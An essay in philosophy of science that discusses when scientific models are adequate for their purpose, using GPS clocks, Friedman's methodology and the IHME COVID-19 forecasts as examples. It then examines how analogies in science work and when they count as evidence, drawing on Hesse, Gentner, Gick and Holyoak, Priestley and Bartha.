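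Parker also describes a model of the Rhine delta that Dutch researchers built to compare water policies up to 2100. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies, so they accepted a coarse one. They checked whether, for past years, it correctly placed the water levels of certain lakes above or below the thresholds for serious damage. They could not test its long-range predictions directly, since at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. They judged the model adequate after it passed a series of such checks, but Parker notes that they did not explain why those checks were enough.

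### Newton's laws and the satellite clocks

The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) show how a theory can be adequate for one job and inadequate for another. Engineers can calculate the orbits of most spacecraft well enough with Newton's laws. Relativity changes a GPS satellite's acceleration by only about 5 parts in 10 billion. Ignoring this puts the satellite's calculated position off by less than half a metre after a day, which is too little to matter for pointing an antenna at it.

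But the satellites also carry clocks. A receiver finds its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond causes a distance error of 300 metres. Newtonian physics implies that clocks run at the same rate everywhere, but according to relativity, two effects make the satellite's clock run at a different rate from one on the ground.

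The satellite's speed, v, makes its clock run slow by a fraction v²/2c², where c is the speed of light:

3,874² / (2 × 299,792,458²) ≈ 8.35 × 10⁻¹¹

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock loses about 7.2 microseconds a day. Weaker gravity makes it run fast by a fraction (GM/c²)(1/R − 1/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, R its radius and r the radius of the orbit. GM/c² is 4.435 millimetres, which gives

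0.004435 × (1/6,371,000 − 1/26,560,000) ≈ 5.29 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a gain of about 45.7 microseconds a day. The net gain is 38.5 microseconds a day, and light travels about 11.5 kilometres in that time.

This is the error in the distance to one satellite. The error in a phone's position, which it is often mistaken for, would be much smaller at first. A receiver uses at least four satellites to calculate its own clock's error along with its position, and the calculation treats an error shared by all the satellites as an error in the receiver's clock. Engineers remove most of the drift by setting the satellite clocks to run slow before launch, by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The error in the satellite's acceleration is almost the same fraction, so the size of the errors does not explain why the clock error matters and the acceleration error doesn't.

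### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Economic models usually assume that people and firms always choose whatever best serves their goals, but early experiments suggested that people do not. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman replied that false assumptions are acceptable if the model predicts accurately in the area it is meant for. For example, assuming there is no air resistance works well for a baseball dropped from a low height but badly for a feather. Friedman thought we should judge whether an assumption is good enough by testing its predictions.

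Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, accepts this but objects to Friedman's next step. Friedman held that the success of such models elsewhere in economics is indirect evidence for a new prediction, that competitive labour markets have less racial and religious discrimination. Weatherson replies that an idealization that is harmless in one use can cause serious errors in another. For instance, the assumption that gas molecules never collide with one another gives the right pressure but the wrong speed for a gas spreading through a room. Without collisions, an oxygen molecule would cross five metres in about a hundredth of a second, but in perfectly still air it typically takes about a week. Weatherson concludes that economists must test every new prediction separately, which he doubts Friedman would have accepted.

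Bob McGrew, a reader who commented on Weatherson's essay, suggested that economists need not test everything if they know why an idealization works in one market, because they can check whether the same reason applies in another. For example, prices may depend on a few rational traders who drive the others out of business, and rational employers may do the same to employers who discriminate. Weatherson agreed that the inference is better when the two cases are closely related, but thought Friedman had not kept to such cases.

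In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the general objection to judging a model only by its predictions. A road test would tell a buyer enough about a used car if it covered every road and every year of the car's future. Since it doesn't, the buyer also has reason to open the bonnet, because a mechanic's report of worn brakes is evidence about journeys the buyer has not yet made. Economists are in the same position when they use a model under a new tax law or in a financial crisis. They have no record of its predictions in those conditions, so they need to know which assumptions produced its earlier successes and whether those assumptions still hold.

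Friedman can answer that we can't judge a model by its realism alone, since every model contains false assumptions and most of them are harmless. That is true, but checking the assumptions is still useful if the person doing it knows which ones matter.

### The COVID-19 forecasts of spring 2020

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in each US state. Its researchers fitted a curve to death counts, which they thought were more reliable than case counts. Most other groups simulated how infection passes from person to person.

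Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, give the equation. The cumulative death rate on day t is

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter p is the final total, β is the day on which deaths peak, and α controls how quickly they rise. IHME estimated the effect of social distancing from Wuhan, the only place where an outbreak had run its course.

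Daily deaths in this model follow a symmetrical bell curve, so half of all deaths occur by the peak. The curve then falls very quickly. If α is 0.05 and deaths peak at 800 a day, the model gives 294 a day 20 days after the peak and only 15 a day 40 days after it. If deaths instead halved every 20 days, there would still be 200 a day after 40 days. In Spain and several other places, deaths stayed near their peak for some time and then declined more slowly than the model implied.

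On 27 March the central estimate for New York was 10,243 deaths and the upper limit was 26,444. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there. The central estimate for the whole country was about 60,000 for a time in April. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports that deaths passed that figure before the end of the month and exceeded 125,000 by 1 July. The national forecast had a very wide range, though, which Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy* gave as 34,063 to 140,381.

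The short-range forecasts are a stricter test. The true figure should fall outside a sound 95% interval about one time in 20. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports that the intervals for daily deaths in each state missed 49% to 73% of the actual counts between 29 March and 2 April. Findl and Suárez give a figure of 70% for forecasts of the next day's deaths.

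IHME changed the model several times. On 17 April it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which allowed a flat top and a slow decline. The new version followed the deaths of late April and early May much better. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* records that on 4 May IHME added a second stage that tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that a third version dropped the original curve and used splines, which are flexible curves made by joining short pieces.

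### What the forecasters replied

IHME's director, Christopher Murray, defended the original method. He argued that transmission models show infections growing until everybody has caught the disease, which had not happened in Wuhan, where people had changed their behaviour. Hospitals needed to know when the peak would come, and he thought a curve based on observed outbreaks could predict it. His colleague Theo Vos told KQED that the team was becoming more confident about the shape of the curve as data came in from outside the United States. Murray addressed the changing numbers in the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*, saying that "we're adapting as the data comes in" and as critics raised scientific objections.

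Schroeder (2021), a philosopher who has written with Murray, offers a stronger defence in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*. Schroeder argues that the model projected what would happen under full social distancing and was never a forecast of what would actually happen. Its web page was headed "projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never did this. The model could therefore have been right that strict measures everywhere would have kept deaths to about 60,000. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave. Schroeder admits that Murray himself called the model's output a forecast.

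This defence may hold for the national total, but it doesn't explain the slow decline in Spain, which had a strict lockdown, or the failures of the next-day intervals. People who die of COVID-19 tomorrow usually caught it weeks ago, so tomorrow's deaths hardly depend on whether a state closes its schools next week. Reporting delays made the daily counts jump about, but a 95% interval for those counts has to allow for that.

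Schroeder's distinction shows how the model's adequacy changed with its users. IHME first built the model to help hospitals around Seattle, where strict distancing began early, so its projection, which assumed distancing, was close to a forecast. The White House then cited the model to support a short extension of much weaker measures, for which the model made no projection. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, finds a similar difficulty with scientific data. Wallis argues that when some people produce data and others use them, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard for evaluating the data.

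### Uncertainty inside a model and outside it

IHME's intervals reflected uncertainty about p, α and β, but not about whether the bell curve was the right shape. Thompson and Smith had warned against this kind of mistake a year earlier in *Escape from model-land* (2019). Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which the model's assumptions are true. Probabilities calculated there can be mathematically correct and still be poor guides to real events, because anything the model cannot produce gets a probability of zero. Before 2008, for instance, many central banks' models had no financial sector, so they could not produce a banking crisis.

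More computing doesn't remove the problem. Forecasters can allow for uncertain measurements by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, but every run uses the same faulty equations. In a chaotic system, small differences grow rapidly. If the equations introduce an error of one part in a thousand and it doubles at every step, after ten steps it is about as large as the quantity being predicted. Thompson and Smith call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which the small error is in the starting point. Some philosophers dispute how common the hawkmoth effect is in real models, but a model can also fail without chaos, as the bell curve did.

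Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. The first is for "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and can compare each one with the outcome. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository* does this for deaths in US counties, using the largest percentage error of the last five daily forecasts as the margin around the next one. If the last five errors were 3%, 8%, 5%, 2% and 6%, the margin would be 8%. As long as conditions stay the same, the next error has only a one in six chance of being the largest of the six, so the interval should contain the actual death count about 83% of the time. The interval could still miss if the epidemic changed suddenly, but setting its width doesn't require believing the model.

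For "climate-like" tasks, such as predicting the temperature in 2100, nobody can collect a record of successes and failures in time. Thompson and Smith recommend that experts instead state openly how far they trust the model. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, gave the real temperature in 2100 only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the range that contained 90% of its models' results. But nobody can check this judgement in time either, and it came from scientists who had worked on the models themselves.

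In June 2020, Andrea Saltelli, who studies how governments use models, and colleagues published a manifesto on policy models in *Nature*, titled *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They want modellers to vary all their uncertain assumptions together and publish how much the results change, which extends Box's concern with sensitivity to false assumptions. They also want modellers to avoid adding detail that increases the uncertainty, say whose interests and questions shaped the model, consider what harm a falsely precise number could do, and admit when nobody knows the answer.

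Varying the assumptions would have helped with the bell curve if IHME had included lopsided curves from the start. But it cannot reveal the effect of a cause that every version omits, which is also why agreement among models does not prove them right. Of the proposals, admitting ignorance therefore deals most directly with model-land, though it is also the hardest for an adviser to follow when a minister has asked for a number.

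### When the saying becomes an excuse

"All models are wrong" is a fair reply to someone who complains that a model leaves things out, but not to someone who shows that it failed at the job its makers proposed it for.

Modellers can make it harder to excuse a failed model by stating its purpose and the tolerable error before the results arrive. Otherwise, they can relabel a failed forecast as a projection, or a failed projection as an illustration. Lowering the aim can still be legitimate. The philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed judging climate models by whether they reveal real possibilities, because it is so hard to show that they can predict long-term changes within a stated margin. Parker accepts that this easier purpose may still be worthwhile. But people need to know that the purpose has changed before they rely on the results.

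Commenting on Weatherson's essay, the economist John Quiggin observed that, by Friedman's standard, economists should drop the assumption of perfect choice whenever another assumption predicts better. In his view, many of them instead worked hard to find an explanation that preserved it. They treated predictive success only as a reason to keep a false assumption.

Thompson and Smith reject another defense of a poor model, that it is the best available. They have worked with the START Network, a group of aid organizations that takes 72 hours to decide whether to release money after a warning of a crisis. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, so the network can act on them. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecasts to contain almost no useful information, and they would advise the network to ignore them and decide on social, economic and practical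 grounds.

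## How an analogy works and how it steers intuition

An analogy can help scientists understand something new, as water waves helped physicists think about light. It can also mislead, as when people thought of chemical changes as a kind of rotting. Both examples come from the psychologist Gentner's *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980). The way people get from a likeness to a conclusion helps explain why the results differ so much.

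### Hesse's two columns

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the British philosopher Mary Hesse wrote out analogies as tables with one column for the source and one for the target. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces a very simple one, for somebody wondering whether people live on the Moon. Here it is with a few more rows, which come from the discussion of Hesse by Frigg, in *Models and Theories*:

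| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | Positive |
| Solid and opaque | Solid and opaque | Positive |
| Lit by the Sun | Lit by the Sun | Positive |
| Has an atmosphere | Has no atmosphere | Negative |
| Has a core | ? | Neutral |
| Has people | ? | Neutral |

Hesse called the likenesses and differences along each row horizontal relations. Vertical relations are the links within a column, which are usually causal. People on Earth need its air to live, but they don't need the Earth to be opaque. Because of this vertical relation, the Moon's lack of an atmosphere is a strong reason to doubt that anyone lives there, even though the table lists three likenesses and only one difference.

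The positive, negative and neutral parts depend on what people know at the time, so rows can move between them. Frigg gives the example of the Moon's core. When Hesse was writing, nobody knew whether the Moon had a core like the Earth's. Researchers have since found that it does, so that row now belongs to the positive analogy.

Every question mark in the table is a possible research project. Someone who had never thought about the Earth's interior would have little reason to ask about the Moon's. Physicists got questions about light from sound in the same way. Loudness corresponds to brightness, pitch to colour and echoes to reflections, and since sound travels through air, they asked what light travels through. The question was reasonable, but it led them to work on the ether for much of the nineteenth century. An analogy can also fail to suggest good questions. Nothing in the Earth's column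 would prompt anyone to ask why the Moon always shows us the same side.

The likenesses between the Earth and the Moon are a material analogy, a likeness in observable features or causal relations. In a formal analogy, the two systems obey the same equations, so a solution for one also works for the other, but they may have nothing else in common. Frigg's example is a pendulum and an electric circuit made of a coil and a capacitor (a device that stores charge). Charge flows back and forth in the circuit as the weight swings on its string. The formula for the pendulum's period, 2π√(L/g), becomes 2π√(inductance × capacitance) for the charge, where inductance measures how strongly the coil resists changes in the current. A circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.1 farads therefore has almost the same period as a one-metre pendulum.

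### Whether physicists need the picture

Pierre Duhem, who scorned Thomson's ether of boxes and gyroscopes, thought physics could do without such pictures. For him, a theory was a set of mathematical statements that summarized experimental laws. He considered mechanical models an English habit and said nothing showed better how differently the English built science (quoted in notes on his work from CAPHI (2013), a French philosophy research centre). In electrostatics, for example, he wrote that a French or German physicist used abstract lines of force, while an English one imagined elastic threads pulling charged bodies together.

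Almost fifty years after Duhem's death, Hesse replied to him with an imaginary dialogue between a modern follower of Duhem and a follower of the English physicist Norman Campbell. Campbell had argued that an analogy is an essential part of a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that many other theories could explain the same laws of heat conduction as Joseph Fourier's theory, and that only the analogy in Fourier's theory distinguished it from the others.

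Hesse's main argument was that theories have to grow. A major function of a model, according to a line quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, is "to suggest extensions of the theory". For example, when the ideal gas law, PV = RT, turns out to be inaccurate, the equation itself doesn't show how to correct it. But a physicist who pictures a gas as tiny billiard balls will soon ask whether the balls take up room, and this leads to van der Waals's correction of V to V − b.

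Duhem's follower can answer that the physicist could add terms to the equation until it fitted the measurements. That works, but the physicist then has to measure the new coefficients again at every temperature. But billiard balls do not attract one another, so the billiard-ball picture suggests only half of van der Waals's correction.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Duhem objected to imaginary mechanisms, not to comparisons between the laws of two fields. James Clerk Maxwell's early work on electricity was partly a comparison of this kind. According to Frigg, Maxwell treated lines of electric force as tubes carrying an imaginary incompressible fluid. The direction of the flow represented the direction of the force, and its speed represented the strength. If this fluid flows steadily out of a single point, the same amount must cross every sphere centered on that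 point each second. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the area, so the fluid crosses it at a quarter of the speed. The force from an electric charge also falls to a quarter at twice the distance.

Maxwell worked out equations for the fluid and applied them to electricity. Physicists today can use and test his results without thinking about a fluid, so Duhem was right that a finished theory does not need the analogy. But Hesse's claim was about how physicists find new equations, and Maxwell's use of the fluid is evidence for it.

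### Relations before features

Hesse's table does not explain how people decide which items to put side by side. Gentner proposed an explanation in 1983, called structure mapping. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("the water is warm"), from relations, which connect several ("the tap fills the bath"). In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) explain the theory by comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub, as researchers at MIT have done.

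To understand an analogy, people first match the relations in one situation with those in the other. Water enters a bathtub from the tap and leaves by the drain, while carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere through emissions and leaves it when, for example, plants and oceans absorb it. This pairs the tub with the atmosphere, the tap with emissions and the drain with absorption. The tub looks nothing like the atmosphere, but both hold what flows in until it flows out. Each item gets only one partner, so the drain can't stand for both emissions and absorption.

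People can often line up two systems in several ways, and they prefer the one that matches the largest connected set of relations. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. "Something flows into something" is true of both the tub and the atmosphere, but it is an isolated match. The relation "the inflow and the outflow together determine how fast the level changes" ties several matches together, so people give it more weight.

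The last step is to complete the pattern. If part of the connected system is present in the source but missing from the target, people carry it over as a guess. Suppose the tap runs at 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5. If the tap is turned down to 8, the tub still gains water, at 3 litres a minute instead of 5. The level will fall only when less comes in than goes out. The corresponding guess about the atmosphere is correct, since a small cut in emissions slows the rise of carbon dioxide without reversing it. People don't draw guesses about the atmosphere from the bubble bath, because it has nothing to do with the water level in the tub.

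A simpler theory is that people count the features two things share and subtract the ones that differ. On this theory, a bathtub should be useless for learning about the atmosphere, since the two share almost no features. The theory also doesn't explain why people carry over the rule about the water level but not the bubble bath.

The two theories make different predictions about a picture test. One row has circles 5, 4 and 3 centimetres wide, and another has circles 4, 3 and 2 centimetres wide. People are asked which circle in the second row goes with the 3-centimetre circle in the first. If they match by features, they should choose the middle circle, which is the same size, and if they match by relations, they should choose the 2-centimetre circle, which is also the smallest in its row. Gentner and Smith report that people who have been led to compare the two rows choose the smallest.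 They also cite a 1991 study by Catherine Clement and Gentner, in which people were more likely to carry a fact over to the target if it was connected to other facts that the source and target shared.

Critics say that structure mapping leaves out people's goals. The psychologist Keith Holyoak defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal. Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, agrees, citing cases from the history of science and from bioengineering laboratories in which the problem determined which relations the scientists compared. The scientists also often had to build a source because no ready-made one existed, as Maxwell did when he invented a fluid to suit his purpose. Gentner and her colleagues answer that people can understand an analogy they merely hear, with no problem to solve. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a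 scientist chooses between two well-connected systems of relations when only one bears on the problem. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement on the basic process, in which people align relations and pair objects according to their roles.

### Water in pipes and electricity in wires

Flowing water is the most common analogy for electricity. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out many of the correspondences in this table, to which the last four rows add some that fail:

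| Water system | Electric circuit | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | Wire | Yes |
| Pump or raised reservoir | Battery | Yes |
| Narrow section of pipe | Resistor | Yes |
| Pressure difference | Voltage | Yes |
| Flow (litres per second) | Current (charge per second) | Yes |
| More pressure, more flow | More voltage, more current | Yes |
| Narrower section, less flow | More resistance, less current | Yes |
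| As much water leaves a junction as enters it | As much current leaves a junction as enters it | Yes |
| Water is wet and transparent | Current is neither | No |
| Water pours out of a cut pipe | Current stops when someone cuts the wire | No |
| An open valve lets water through | An open switch stops the current | No |
| Doubling the pipe's radius multiplies smooth flow by 16 | Doubling the wire's radius multiplies current by 4 | No |

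The wetness of water is an attribute, and nobody who understands the analogy expects it to carry over. The difference between doubling the radius of a pipe and of a wire is less obvious, because the two systems seem to obey the same law. For water flowing smoothly through a pipe of radius r and length L, Poiseuille's law gives

flow = πr⁴ × pressure difference / (8 × viscosity × L)

For a wire of the same size, Ohm's law gives

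current = πr² × voltage / (resistivity × L)

where resistivity measures how strongly the metal opposes a current. In both cases, doubling the push doubles the flow, and doubling the length halves it. But the flow of water depends on the fourth power of the radius and the current only on the square.

Resistance arises in different places in a pipe and in a wire. Water sticks to the wall of the pipe, and each layer drags on the next, so the water in the middle moves fastest. A pipe with twice the radius has four times the cross-section, and its water also moves four times as fast on average, because more of it is far from the wall. Electrons lose their momentum throughout the metal. They drift no faster in a thick wire than in a thin one of the same length at the same voltage, so the thick wire carries more current only because its cross-section is larger. Replacing a thick wire with four wires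 of half its radius therefore leaves the current unchanged, while replacing a thick pipe with four pipes of half its radius cuts the flow to a quarter.

The analogy becomes even less accurate when the water is turbulent, as it usually is in household pipes with the tap fully open. Doubling the flow then takes between three and four times the pressure, while doubling the current through an ordinary wire still takes twice the voltage. The analogy is therefore good enough to explain why a second battery can make a lamp brighter, but a builder who used it to choose a cable's thickness would get the wrong answer.

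### Pipes, crowds and wrong answers about circuits

People who say that electricity "flows" might be using the analogy to think, or they might just have borrowed the word. To find out which, Gentner and Gentner reasoned that if people think with the analogy, then people with different analogies should make different mistakes.

The main rival to water is a moving crowd, in which electrons push through a wire like people through a corridor and a resistor is a narrow gate. Gentner and Gentner chose four circuits on which the two pictures should lead people in different directions. Suppose a 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor give a current of 2 amperes. Adding a second battery or resistor has these effects:

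| Change to the circuit | Current | Picture that makes the answer easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series (end to end) | 4 amperes | Water: one reservoir on top of another doubles the height, and so the pressure |
| Second battery in parallel (side by side) | 2 amperes | Water: two reservoirs at the same level are no higher than one |
| Second resistor in series | 1 ampere | Crowd: everyone has to get through two gates in a row |
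| Second resistor in parallel | 4 amperes | Crowd: twice as many people can get through two gates side by side |

Someone who pictures neither water nor a crowd might guess that adding batteries always increases the current and adding resistors always reduces it. That guess gets the direction right when the batteries or resistors are in series, but wrong when they are in parallel. The water picture encourages the mistake about parallel resistors because a narrow pipe looks like an obstacle, and two obstacles seem worse than one. One student made this mistake while thinking about pipes, but when the experimenter suggested imagining a crowd instead, the student quickly saw that two gates would let twice as many people through.

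In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics compared the current in each of the four circuits with the current in the simple one. They then reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed only 15 of them: eight who had pictured moving objects throughout, and seven who had pictured a fluid throughout and also understood how reservoirs behave. As predicted, the fluid group did better with batteries than with resistors, while the moving-objects group did better with resistors.

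This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis left out more than half of the students, and those who chose a picture for themselves may have differed in other ways. The statistical result was also borderline. Gentner and Gentner reported an F value of 4.53 as significant at the 5% level, but the usual threshold for groups of this size is 4.67.

The second experiment avoided self-selection by teaching each of 18 students one picture. Five learned about reservoirs and six about pumps. The other seven learned about a crowd of mice running through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. As predicted, the crowd group did better on parallel resistors. In 93% of their answers, they said the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. That scoring was generous, because "equal" was accepted as well as the correct answer,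 "greater". On a second task, where only "greater" counted as correct, the figures were 71% for the crowd, 50% for pumps and 40% for reservoirs, and the differences were not significant.

The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned about reservoirs should have found parallel batteries easy, but only 40% of their answers about the voltage were right, compared with 64% for the crowd group. Gentner and Gentner found that the students didn't understand reservoirs either. They got only 35% of the questions about water flow right. In later interviews, people often described water as starting out strong and weakening along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about electric current.

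Gentner and Gentner concluded that an analogy can pass on only what a person believes about the source, including any mistakes. The matching mistakes about water and electricity support this, but they reached this explanation after their prediction had failed. A better test would make sure the students understood reservoirs before teaching them the analogy.

### The general and the tumour

The students in the second experiment knew which analogy to use, but outside a laboratory, people have to think of one themselves. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how often people do this, first in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and then in a 1983 paper.

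They used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. The doctor must use rays to destroy the tumour but spare the tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

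Before seeing the problem, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the small groups to the weak rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue they pass through. But in both cases the full force can't be sent along one path.

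About 10% of people who had not read a story came up with the converging rays. After reading about the general, about 30% did. Pedone et al. (2001) report that roughly another 50% found the solution when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. The textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* gives the total after a hint as 75% to 92%. The people who needed the hint remembered the story and could apply it when prompted, but they had not thought of it while looking at the medical problem.

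The story also affected which solution people found. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version, in which the general discovers an unguarded road, to suggest sending the rays down the patient's throat. People told to use the story tended to propose the solution that matched the version they had read. They did so less often if the general's problem was very different from the doctor's, even when the general's solution would have worked for the doctor. Structure mapping can explain this, because in that theory people transfer a solution as part of a larger system of matching relations.

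Structure mapping does not by itself explain why so few people thought of the story unprompted. The simpler theory of matching features better explains what people remember. They tend to recall cases with similar objects and settings, so a problem about a tumour is unlikely to remind them of a story about a fortress.

Some psychologists objected that this was caused by the laboratory setting, where people have to use a story they have just read to solve a problem they don't care about. Nersessian similarly notes that people seem to find analogies quite easily in ordinary life. In one study that supported the objection, people produced far more analogies when they had to win an argument. But some of them may have made up their analogies on the spot instead of remembering them.

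In a 2015 study, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino used popular films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, to test when people draw on an analogy. Participants had to argue for a course of action in a new situation that had the same structure as a scene from a film. Gentner's 2025 article reports that 70% used the film when the new situation also resembled it on the surface, and only 30% when it did not. So the first analogy that comes to mind is often the one that looks most like the new case, whether or not it works the same way.

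Experts are better than beginners at remembering cases with the same structure, and in everyday life, things that look alike often work alike. Kurtz and Loewenstein's *Converging on a new role for analogy in problem solving and retrieval* describes good evidence that people who compare two cases with the same structure are more likely to remember them when they meet a third.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

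Some psychologists think a cue much smaller than a story can change how people reason. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave almost 500 people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but both versions included the same crime statistics. Just over 70% of those who read about a beast proposed that the city respond with tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with about 55% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only about 3% pointed to the metaphor, while the majority cited the statistics.

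The result fits structure mapping well. People catch and cage a dangerous animal, so comparing crime to one suggests policing. They look for the source of an infection and try to stop it spreading, so comparing crime to an infection suggests dealing with causes such as poverty.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues published four experiments that added a version of the report with no metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their opinions before they read anything. They found no difference between the beast, the virus and the plain version. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The original study had no plain version, so it couldn't show whether the beast had made people tougher, the virus had made them more lenient, or both.

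Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first study, so their old list of policies no longer matched how people distinguished enforcement from reform. With new materials, they again found an effect of the metaphor. Their explanation may be right, but an effect that appears only with carefully updated materials can't be counted on when a newspaper calls crime a beast. Readers of such a story usually have opinions about crime already, whereas the students in the circuit experiments knew almost nothing about electricity except what they had learned from the analogy.

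## When an analogy counts as evidence

People can find a bad analogy compelling, so philosophers have looked for ways to tell when an analogy's conclusion deserves belief. Arguments from analogy expect things that are alike in some known ways to be alike in another, but this basic form is not enough to justify the conclusion. For example, Thomas Reid used it to argue that the other planets may have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth.

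Shared features alone would support far too many conclusions. The asteroid Ida resembles the Earth in every way Reid listed: it orbits the sun, gets light from it, turns on its axis and has a small moon. Reid's argument would therefore imply that Ida, a bare rock about 60 kilometres long, is inhabited. The same form of argument also supports the opposite conclusion. Mars shares most of Reid's features with our Moon, which is lifeless, so Mars should be lifeless too.

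John Stuart Mill proposed counting likenesses. He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in another, provided we know a good deal about both. Mill dismissed Reid's argument because we knew so little about the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to count properties. Sunlight could count as one likeness or two (light and warmth), and whoever presents the argument chooses the list.

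Some likenesses are worthless as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans of the same colour with lines of the same length. Being the same colour and being the same length have the same logical structure: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to be found in groups.

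### Priestley's hollow sphere

The chemist Joseph Priestley made a more successful argument in 1769. A hollow sphere with electric charge spread over its surface has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no net gravitational pull on an object inside. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that the electric force does too.

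The forces cancel everywhere inside the shell only if the law is inverse-square. Two narrow cones that meet tip to tip at a point inside the shell and open in opposite directions each cut a patch out of it. If one patch is twice as far away as the other, it is twice as wide and twice as high, so it contains four times as much matter. Under an inverse-square law, each gram of the far patch pulls a quarter as hard as a gram of the near one, so the two patches' pulls cancel. If doubling the distance only halved the force, the far patch would pull twice as hard as the near one. If it cut the force to an eighth, the far patch would pull half as hard. The whole shell divides into pairs of patches like these, so the same reasoning applies to all of it.

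Priestley was right about the electric force. A good test of analogies should therefore explain why his argument was better than Reid's, using only what people knew at the time.

### Hesse's requirements

Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the target. Finally, the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection.

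Reid's argument meets Hesse's requirements fairly well. Its likenesses are observable, and at least one of them, sunlight, helps to sustain life on Earth. No one in 1785 had shown that the planets lacked something essential, such as water, but that was because astronomers knew so little about them. Hesse's last requirement rules out only known differences, so an argument can pass more easily when less is known. Norton quotes Hesse as saying that the likeness supporting an argument for people on Venus is greater than for the Moon, because Venus is more like the Earth. Venus is nearly the Earth's size, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead.

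Priestley's better argument fits Hesse's demand for observable likenesses less well, because nobody had observed gravity inside a hollow planet. That half of the main likeness was a mathematical result. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton complains that Hesse's demand disparages the fruitful analogy between gravity and electricity, which rests on a shared equation. Whether a difference between the two forces is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer. Gravity only attracts, while charges can also repel, but this doesn't affect Priestley's argument, because two equal pushes cancel just as two equal pulls do.

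Requiring a causal connection can also exclude good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed rods attract the fluid, so he predicted that they would also attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and the attraction to points, only that the electrical fluid had both.

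### Bartha's two tests

Like Hesse, Paul Bartha looks at how features are connected within the source, but he allows connections other than causes, such as a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) requires that this connection, which he calls the prior association, be stated clearly. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the connection could extend to the target, a condition he calls the potential for generalization. To check this, he lists the factors the connection depends on. At least one must be known to hold in the target, and none may be known to fail there.

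Someone defending Reid would now have to explain how sunlight and the other features on his list make life possible on Earth. Any reasonable explanation includes liquid water, which he did not list. The analogy therefore fails for Ida, which has a moon but which we know has no liquid water. It could still be made for the planets in 1785, because they had sunlight and nobody knew whether they had water.

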